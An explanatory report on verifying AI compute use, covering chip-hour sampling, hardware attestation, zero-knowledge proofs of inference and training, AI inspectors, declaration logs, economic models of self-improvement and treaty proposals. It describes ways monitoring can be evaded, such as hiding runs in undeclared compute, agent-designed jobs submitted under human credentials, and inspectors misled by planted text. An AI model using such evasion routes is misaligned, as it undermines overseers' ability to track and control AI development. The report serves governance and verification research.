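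The chance that random checks will find a false job depends mostly on the share of jobs that are false, and hardly at all on the total number of jobs. If a developer hid one large training run among a million small jobs, 300 checks would have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. The verifier should therefore sample random chip-hours instead of random jobs. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, a secret run on 1,000 of them uses 1 per cent of the chip-hours even if it has a single entry in the log, so 300 samples would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting it.

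A falsely declared campaign the size of Athanor, with 32 GPUs, would use 0.032 per cent of the chip-hours. The verifier would need about 9,400 draws for the same confidence. If each took an hour to rerun, checking them all would use less than half a per cent of the site's capacity for one day. This assumes that the verifier can rerun one chip's share of a larger job separately, which requires good records of what the chip received from the others.

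*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes two ways to defeat a disclosure regime: deceiving auditors about the compute they can see, and doing prohibited work on compute they can't see. Rerunning a random sample of declared jobs helps only with the first, because the sample will never include an undeclared job. Chip records and power measurements would have to help with the second.

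Even perfect coverage would reveal only false declarations. If a developer truthfully declared that Athanor's jobs were fine-tuning runs, every rerun would match the declaration, so the verifier would flag nothing.

### Signed reports from the chip

Attestation avoids the rerun by having the hardware report what it loaded. When the machine starts, a protected part of it computes a hash of the software. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs that number and the hash with a key that only the chip holds. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of an approved program. The random number is new each time, so the operator can't reuse an old report.

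Some AI accelerators already have a feature that, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, can provide evidence that nobody has tampered with the code, that the expected model is loaded and that both are running in an encrypted environment. The verifier has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and whoever manages the keys. That may be acceptable to a business customer, but a government that relied on reports from a rival country's chips would want much stronger evidence.

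The operator also has physical possession of the machine, and current systems offer limited protection against someone who opens it to extract the key. Tamper-evident enclosures would help. Current systems also typically can't handle training or inference for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

Signatures may also need replacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that the US government and eight large technology companies are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Their statements aren't specifically about attestation, but if someone could forge a chip's signatures, its reports would be worthless. A key built into hardware is also harder to replace than a password.

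### Zero-knowledge proofs and FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator convince a verifier that a computation took place without revealing its private inputs, such as a model's weights. The verifier doesn't need a trusted chip or a secure room, but the method requires a large amount of extra computation.

In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a specific model produced a specific reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that customers currently can't check whether a routing service substituted another model to save money or an attacker altered the reply.

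*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes FlashProve's two phases. The provider first publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights. This takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment covers around 16 million requests. For each request, a GPU then produces a proof that the committed model generated the reply. The customer's computer can check the proof without a GPU, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights.

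Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100 proved about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference on the same model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

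Proving a reply takes 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, so a service that runs on 1,000 GPUs would need another 72,000 to prove every reply. But FlashProve creates its proofs after the model has replied, so a verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. The provider would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the verifier wanted. One H100 could prove a sample of 300 requests, at 1,024 tokens each, in about 47 minutes, and checking the proofs one after another would take about 85 minutes.

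Users still have to trust the software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol can't be used to prove false statements and doesn't leak the weights. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the code that runs all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

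FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens per request is a more serious obstacle for monitoring research. An agent that reads code, crash reports and the results of earlier experiments needs a much longer context. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the startup Attestable has announced a system with a 16,000-token window but describes its benchmarks as alpha results. Neither window would be long enough for an agent that works for days.

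The proof also applies only to the reply. A GPU could produce an approved answer in one second and spend the rest of the minute training another model, so the verifier would still need to account for the chip's remaining time.

### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove than inference because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the weight updates. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) compared earlier systems. The table adds FlashProve to that comparison. The systems ran on different hardware, so their speeds are only roughly comparable.

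| System | What it proves | Largest model | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | Inference | 81 million weights | About an hour |
| zkLLM | Inference, one forward pass | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| FlashProve | Inference, a reply within 1,024 tokens of context | 400 billion weights, 17 billion active | About 110 tokens per second |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |

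VeriLoRA is the most advanced measured result for training in this comparison. It covers LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. At 250 seconds per step, proving a run of 1,000 steps on one A100 chip would take almost three days, even if joining the steps together took no time. For full training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost by about 500,000.

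They propose to avoid most of that cost by proving only a random sample of steps:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. During training, the chips also hash selected intermediate results, while devices on the cables between servers hash the traffic. The developer can't alter the evidence from the cables.
3. An auditor picks steps at random. The developer reruns them from stored weights and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the results match the hashes and the declared procedure.

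This way, the auditor could confirm that a run had stayed below a compute threshold without learning the model's design. The estimated overhead for training is only 2 to 10 per cent, not counting the work of producing the proofs. Most of this overhead comes from making the GPUs give exactly repeatable results, which slowed a test on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. Storage is also manageable. Each saved copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps requires 81 terabytes.

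Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable proof of concept within about three years, compared with six to ten for chips designed for verification. They list thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. It also provides no independent evidence of traffic inside a server, so the devices on the cables would have recorded nothing of Athanor's training jobs, which each fitted into one server.

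These gaps may close, since the paper describes the missing features as additions to the design. But even a complete proof would show only that the developer had followed its declared procedure, not whether a person or an AI agent had written that procedure.

### AI inspectors

Somebody has to read the developer's files to learn who designed an experiment. Developers don't want outsiders to do that, and a large company produces far more code and transcripts than human inspectors could read. An AI inspector might help with both problems by reading the files inside a sealed environment and returning only a minimal answer.

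The isolated machines in the *System overview* design could host such an inspector, because they already return only an agreed disclosure. Suppose the question is "Did an AI system choose this experiment?" and the permitted answers are "yes", "no" and "unclear". The developer would load the code, the transcripts and the record of who launched the job, and the machines would check them against earlier commitments. The inspector would read everything and give one of the three answers, and the machines would then erase their memory.

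A choice among three answers carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of information, so 300 answers could reveal at most about 475 bits (60 bytes), roughly one line of text. The developer could therefore strictly limit how much it disclosed, provided that information could get out only through the answers.

Both sides would have to trust the inspector's answers. They could examine its weights together and use attestation or a rerun to confirm that the machines had loaded those weights, but this wouldn't show that the answers were correct. The inspector might give wrong answers because the research was unfamiliar or because text in the developer's files influenced it. A regulator could test it by mixing in cases with known answers. If it got 300 randomly chosen test cases right, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on similar cases was below 1 per cent, by the same arithmetic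 as for random reruns. A developer trying to deceive the inspector would avoid cases like those in the test, so other teams should also try to fool it before anyone relied on it.

*AViD Workshop 2026* still lists confidential analysis by AI models as a question for future research. Such analysis is the only method in this section that could give evidence about a job's purpose without a person reading the files. A rerun, an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof would establish which program ran, but the AI model doing the analysis could also read the conversation that led to it.

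### Inference-only verification

A simpler goal is to show that a cluster runs only approved, finished models and does no training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, describes how rerunning a sample of the declared work or using zero-knowledge proofs could check that work, and how other measures could account for undeclared computation. Governments could use these checks to support a coordinated global pause on training.

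Supporters have practical reasons for starting there. Current methods make it technically feasible to prove which version of a model is running, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, and developers already want to know whether an insider has tampered with their models. Anthropic says proofs of inference could be part of a toolkit for checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The verifier's task is also fairly well defined, because the model's weights don't change and the verifier can compare the outputs with a rerun.

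There is also a political reason to check inference alone. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, points out that the tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut down data centres. Inference-only checks could let the data centres reopen and serve customers, which would make a treaty less costly. A note from December 2025, *notes on software based compute usage verification*, similarly suggests that an AI pause might then need less political will. But its author doubts that the purely cryptographic version of the problem is worth solving, since the American and Chinese governments could instead put the GPUs in a data centre in Greenland, where a technician from each country would help set up every GPU.

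*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that simple measures might be enough for a while. It proposes several restrictions, including frequent memory wipes and reruns of outputs, and suggests that any one of them would probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to get around them, "absent rapid AI-driven R&D".

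That condition is a problem here because inference-only verification allows AI-driven research to continue. Running a research agent counts as inference, so an approved model could spend a year designing new training algorithms, writing faster code and generating data for its successor, and every sampled rerun would match the original output.

A complete pause on training would still interrupt the usual form of recursive self-improvement, since no new model could take over the next round of research. The agents could improve their own instructions and tools, but their weights would stay the same. The pause would also have to cover the small training runs in which agents test their ideas, including those on rented servers elsewhere. When it ended, developers could use everything the agents had worked out in the meantime. Lifland calls this build-up a "software overhang" and warns that it could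 cause sudden bursts of progress once training resumes, or that another country could steal the results.

Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. She sees growing interest in it among people who work on compute monitoring, and cites AI 2040, a proposal that recommends developing it first and verified training afterwards. She doesn't think it is useless, and she isn't arguing for going straight to training verification, which she considers more demanding. Training verification would allow some training to continue by checking that it complied with agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of operations.

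Inference-only checks can probably be ready sooner, as their supporters say. But if governments had only those checks, they would have to either stop all training at monitored sites or leave it unchecked. That choice would be especially awkward for a government worried about self-improvement, because companies could keep the research agents running either way. Work on training checks can begin now, before the inference checks are ready, particularly as both need repeatable computation and reliable records.

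The weakness is also less severe if the verifier checks how an approved model is used. According to its summary, the *System overview* design could restrict a cluster to approved models and approved surrounding software, and exclude prohibited uses. An agreement could make AI research a prohibited use. The isolated machines would then have to classify each conversation by topic, which would probably require an AI inspector or something like it.

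### Declaring which model built which

To reveal a self-improvement loop, a developer would have to declare how its models and jobs are connected. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a log that would record much of this information. For a research job, the developer would record the owner, the code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any agents or further jobs that it started. For internal inference, it would record which model ran, which AI research jobs the model launched, and whether its output went into training.

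Their list doesn't specifically include which model a research job produced, which an auditor needs to know to trace one generation of models to the next. A proposal in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) could fill this gap. Developers would file a hash of each checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) with an auditor. They could then use the checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 10 days at first and up to 90 later. Continuing to train the same weights wouldn't count as internal use.

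With both sets of records, an auditor could trace a chain of models in which each launched the training of the next. The table lists the entries needed, how a verifier might test them and what information the developer would reveal.

| Declaration | Possible check | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind each inference job | Rerun or zero-knowledge proof of a sample | Number of models and when each came into use |
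| Person or agent that launched each job | Signed credentials and transcripts | Staff names, team structure, number of agents |
| Model that each training run produced | Rerun or proof of sampled training steps | Number, size and timing of runs |
| Whether a model's output became training data | Comparison of datasets with inference records | The data recipe, and possibly customers' text |
| Who proposed the experiment | Transcripts read by an auditor or AI inspector, and interviews | Research ideas, including the ones that failed |

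Hashes would conceal the weights, but the filing dates would still be visible. A competitor that saw a company file twice as many checkpoints as in the previous quarter could infer that its research had accelerated. Anthropic removed evidence about its own pace from METR's report for a similar reason. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, outside auditors would check the log, and the public would see the overall division of compute and short descriptions of a random sample of projects.

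Customers' privacy also limits what the log can include. Some customers pay for a service that doesn't store their conversations, and Dean and Larsen would exempt those transcripts. Lifland warns that a developer might use a model on its public service for research and bring the results back into the company, or use another company's model. The Athanor campaign used another company's model, so no single log would have contained the whole chain.

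Some compute would also remain uncertain. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, that would be 6,000 accelerators, enough to run about 190 campaigns the size of Athanor at once.

A zero-knowledge proof could reduce what the developer has to reveal. The developer could commit to the log without handing it over and prove a single statement about it, for instance that no chain of models launching training jobs was longer than two. The proof would involve only log entries, so it should take far less computation than proving what a large model computed. But the statement would be only as reliable as the entries. If an engineer submitted a job that an agent had designed, the log would contain a genuine human credential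 and the rerun would match. The auditor would find out about the agent's part only from the transcripts or from the engineer.

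## How much compute self-improvement needs

If auditors miss 6,000 of a site's 100,000 accelerators, the seriousness of the gap depends on how much compute a self-improving loop needs. If AI research stalls without enormous experiments, 6,000 chips are too few to matter much. If enough AI researchers can make up for missing chips, the loop could run on a cluster that no inspector finds. Economists have modeled AI research to find out which is more accurate, but the available data are compatible with both.

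### Compute and labour in one formula

The standard model gives research output Y as a function of research compute K and research labour L:

Y = (aK^r + (1−a)L^r)^(1/r).

K is mainly the compute for experiments, and L is the thinking that people or AI agents do. The number a sets the weight on compute, and r sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−r). This is the percentage by which a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to chips. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of either one eventually holds research back, however plentiful the other is.

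In this example, a = 0.5, K stays at 1 and L starts at 1, so output also starts at 1. If r = −1, the formula simplifies to Y = 2L/(L + 1). Multiplying labour by 100 then raises output to 1.98, and no amount of AI labour can raise it above 2. As r approaches 0, the formula approaches Y = √(K × L), so multiplying labour by 100 multiplies output by 10, and output has no ceiling.

| r | Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
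|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | No ceiling |

The values in the lower three rows are fairly similar at ten times the labour but very different at 10,000 times. A company whose agents had multiplied its research labour by ten would therefore struggle to tell from its own results whether it would later hit a ceiling.

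The ceiling also depends on the weight a. If laboratories are short of good researchers and comparatively rich in chips, a should be lower, and with a = 0.1 the ceiling at r = −1 is ten instead of two. The formula also limits the gains from adding chips. With r = −1 and a = 0.5, unlimited chips could only double the output of a fixed staff, which seems too pessimistic given how much the field has gained from larger computers.

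Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula inside a loop. The quality of a laboratory's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × Y^λ,

where θ is a constant, φ measures whether better algorithms make the next ones easier or harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A. If compute and labour are substitutes, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. If they are complements, it explodes only when φ alone is greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a fixed human staff could then set off an explosion without any AI. With φ = 0.3 and λ = 0.8, for example, the loop runs away if the elasticity is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below.

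The stricter condition assumes that each experiment needs as much compute as before. If better algorithms reduce that compute in proportion, the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of researchers, and φ + λ > 1 is enough at any elasticity. But this reduction may not help if researchers have to test ideas at nearly the size of the largest models. Better algorithms also raise the standard for a leading model, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could still run only the same number of tests at the frontier. Much of the dispute depends on whether small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones.

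### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from laboratories' past choices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and checked how compute per employee changed with relative prices. Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook, pay from company accounts and job adverts, and GPU rental prices from Epoch AI.

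The simpler version gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. With that elasticity and a = 0.5, a hundredfold rise in labour would raise output about 35-fold. The other version measures K as the number of near-frontier experiments that a laboratory can afford. Frontier models had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, so the estimate is best read as zero, meaning that more researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

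Research compute, the crucial variable, was mostly a guess. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending that year implies that it was about nine times training compute. Assuming a constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, so the second estimate cannot draw on how laboratories behaved when that number did change.

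Most of the robustness checks kept the two results far apart. The estimates from DeepMind data alone, which included the best pay data, were 2.30 and −0.01. But when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the higher estimate fell to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, which overstates the agreement. Still, an elasticity just below 1 is a weak bottleneck in practice. With an elasticity of 0.89 and a = 0.5, increasing labour alone could raise output more than 300-fold before reaching the ceiling.

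Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise. Whitfill and Wu also contributed to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper led by Tom Cunningham that classes the 2025 findings as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

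### Calibrations from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating the elasticity and ask instead how much each improvement in a model has to help research. In their calibration, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be threefold a year, which gives 1.
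- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
- The response of research effort to capability is the proportional gain in effort from one more point on the index.

The last number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent a point. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold speedup from using Claude. If that figure is accurate, the gain is about 9 per cent a point, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they add that the gain per point has probably been rising.

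The gap between 9 and 15 per cent depends on assuming that efficiency grows threefold a year. If it grows tenfold while research effort still grows threefold, the return to research becomes ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1, and the requirement falls from 15 to about 7 per cent. The loop would then slightly exceed the requirement on the same evidence. Tenfold is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

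Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating labour as a single quantity, because enough novices would then equal the best researcher. Tadepalli divides research into tasks and sets two conditions for an explosion on fixed chips with a fixed human staff. AI has to take over tasks fast enough, and the same chips have to run AI researchers more and more efficiently. For the second condition, Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52). Any return above 1 is enough. The return for taking over tasks, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, is 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22).

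Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated draws from the plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model counts only the inference compute that runs AI researchers and omits any limits from experiments or training runs; adding those limits could only lower the figure. Perhaps more usefully, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85 per cent of draws in the fastest fifth.

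### The dispute over the bottleneck

Ho thinks that limited compute will probably prevent an explosion. His main evidence is an experiment by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer needed about 1/6 of the compute for the same result at 10^15 operations, and about 1/26 at 3 × 10^16. The savings from a single invention therefore grew as developers built bigger models, and much of what looks like a stream of new ideas may be the effect of scaling up a few old ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, that source of progress would end. Ho also cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 and has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

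The experiment stopped at 10^18 operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10^23. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic. He also thinks better training data explain much of recent progress, including a year when models improved with little growth in training compute. Research agents might be able to keep improving data on fixed hardware, for instance by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Ho puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year at roughly 15 per cent.

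Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, disagree. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns and let software improve faster and faster on the same hardware. Davidson nevertheless calls compute the "best objection" to this view in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several ways around a compute bottleneck: extrapolating better from small experiments, making experiments more efficient, choosing approaches that need less compute, and finding improvements that need no experiments.

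Historical evidence only moderately supports Forethought's view. Tadepalli collects published estimates of the return to software research, with central values from 0.83, for computer chess, to 4. Most of these values are above 1, but most of the ranges around them extend below 1. The estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so they may attribute to research some gains that came from bigger machines. If so, the return on fixed hardware would be lower.

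A third group expects progress to stay near its trend even as AI takes over more of the work. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models will become central to their own development, but predicts that friction will keep progress "more linear than exponential". Phil Trammell identifies one source of friction in a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. A company with millions of virtual researchers might still be limited by how well it can divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

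It is unclear from the 2026 trends whether AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but a loop that fizzles out would also produce a single increase in speed. Progress in a self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating, and a year of data is too short to tell whether it is. Epoch AI's scores in September didn't show a runaway leader either, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on its index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Each 2.7-fold increase in compute adds 6.5 points, so the two-point gap is equivalent to about 1.4 times as much compute. The scores cover only models that Epoch AI could test, so a company could have had a larger lead in private.

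All of this has happened while developers' compute was growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but compute for experiments and agents could still have contributed. A clean test would need a developer to keep its total compute flat while greatly increasing its number of agents, which no leading company is likely to do.

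### What falling compute needs do to a fixed threshold

A legal threshold set in operations can stop covering a dangerous capability as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and a rule that starts at 10^26 will not cover it.

The threefold figure has a weak basis. It comes from a 2024 study summarised in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The study covers only pre-training and found that a wide range of rates fit the data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that two other sources give nearly the same rate, though one of them is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of capability with the least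 compute, and estimates that the compute needed halves every two months.

The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today. The last column assumes 1,000 accelerators that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Such a cluster would fall just below the speed limit in Seferis and Fist's scheme for detecting hidden training.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years | Time on 1,000 accelerators |
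|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 7.9 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 29 days |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 19 hours |

A regulator could divide the threshold by three every year, but that would be far too slow if the compute needed for a given capability were falling tenfold a year. Lowering the threshold also brings in more companies and more harmless work. Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing four to five times a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A fixed threshold therefore catches more and more ordinary products, while the compute needed for the target capability falls below it.

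The fastest rates probably apply to followers more than to leaders. A developer can copy a capability with little compute by distilling a stronger model, and the usual estimates don't count the compute used to train that model. Ho points out that distillation doesn't let the leader get any further with the same chips. The first system able to design its successors would therefore most likely come from a very large training run, at a company that regulators already know about. If that run took 10^27 operations, imitators could reproduce the capability below a 10^26 threshold after about two years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or after one year if it improved tenfold. A working self-improvement loop would shorten that period by speeding up efficiency gains.

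### What each view implies for monitoring

Suppose a secret laboratory has a tenth of a leading developer's compute for experiments (K = 0.1). If r = −1, even unlimited AI labour would raise its output to only a fifth of the leader's initial output. In that case, inspectors could concentrate on large sites, and the 6,000 missing accelerators would matter little. A limit on total chips would also limit the speed of self-improvement.

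If r is close to 0, the same laboratory with a hundred times the labour could produce about three times the leader's starting output. Inspectors would have some chance of finding its agents because they need chips too, but the agents would need fewer chips each year as efficiency improved. Monitoring would be harder still if Forethought is right, because self-improvement that compounds on fixed hardware needs no new chip orders or extra electricity. An outsider would have to look for a shift of compute from experiments to agents, or for better models arriving at shorter intervals from the same number of chips. A cap on hardware could come too late to stop this, and small sites would become more dangerous every month.

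If progress stays near its trend, governments can revise thresholds every year and have time to correct mistakes. Their main problem would be false alarms from rules that treat heavy automation as proof of a runaway self-improvement loop. AI could lead most of a company's research, and its agents could use a large share of the chips, without any such loop.

On any of these views, it would be useful to know how much compute a developer devotes to its research agents. Cunningham and colleagues use this quantity in their calibration but found almost no public data on it. They do quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The statement did not include the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent, or from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent.

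## Proposed agreements and a worked case that combines the evidence

How much inspectors need to know about a company's research depends on what an agreement forbids. They would have to find large training runs to enforce a ban on them, but wouldn't need to know who designed the runs. A ban on self-improvement would require inspectors to distinguish it from ordinary engineering. Three recent proposals for slowing AI development differ considerably in how much inspectors would need to know.

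### A treaty that limits all training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

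Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. That is too slow to be useful for a banned run, though the same cluster could reach 10^22 operations in 18 days.

On their own, these thresholds would miss much automated research. The Athanor campaign used about 5 × 10^21 operations, half the amount at which monitoring starts, and each of its four servers had only eight GPUs. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues also want to stop better algorithms from undermining the thresholds, because governments would otherwise eventually have to monitor home computers. They call this morally undesirable even if it were possible.

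Inspectors would enforce the research rules by interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence and encouraging whistleblowers. MIRI thinks this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. In approved training runs, inspectors would also check that the developer had used only permitted methods, such as those on an agreed list. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

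The list of methods mostly removes the need to tell routine optimisation from recursive self-improvement. An inspector would compare the training code with the list, and a new algorithm would break the rules whether an engineer or an AI agent invented it. The inspector would still have to decide when a tuned version of a permitted method counts as new. The treaty also needs a boundary between research on general AI and permitted work on narrow applications, such as self-driving cars.

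Interviews would be less useful if AI agents did most of the research, since a company could run thousands of copies of a model without hiring anyone. Scher and colleagues partly concede this, writing that if an AI system able to substantially automate AI development already existed, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and that this would take more invasive measures. Their draft treaty, first published in late 2025, concentrates on training because they hope to stop before that point. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development, so the treaty may already need the inference controls it leaves out.

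### Making the research public

Another approach is to let outsiders read the research. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the scenario's policies, called Plan A, governments track chips and monitor data centres, AI companies make all their research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The two countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's newest data centres if the deal collapsed. In their post announcing *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress that the scenario is a recommendation and not a prediction.

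Under the openness that Cotra (2026) describes in *Total research transparency would be nice*, everyone could see roughly anything that a company's AI researchers can see, including training code and model designs. Anyone could also run the experiments those researchers can run. Customers' data would stay private, and nobody, including the researchers, could look at the weights directly.

Cotra, who works at METR, contrasts this with her experience assessing companies from outside. Her team had to prepare questions with an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the material. If the research were public, outsiders could look for problems they hadn't thought to ask about, and researchers at rival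 companies would have the expertise and the motive to report violations.

Plan A therefore doesn't require the governments to define recursive self-improvement in advance. The published files would include agents' transcripts and the history of each model. If one government disliked what it found, the two sides would "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". They would still have to decide what to ban, but they could look at actual research while doing so. If the transcripts ran to ten million pages, they would also need enough people to read and understand them.

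Lui notes that the plan would rely on inference-only verification until research reaches that stage. During that period, any training at a monitored site would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

Cotra acknowledges that this openness would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful firms to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is more likely, although it would make AI systems harder to trust.

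### Thresholds first, restrictions later

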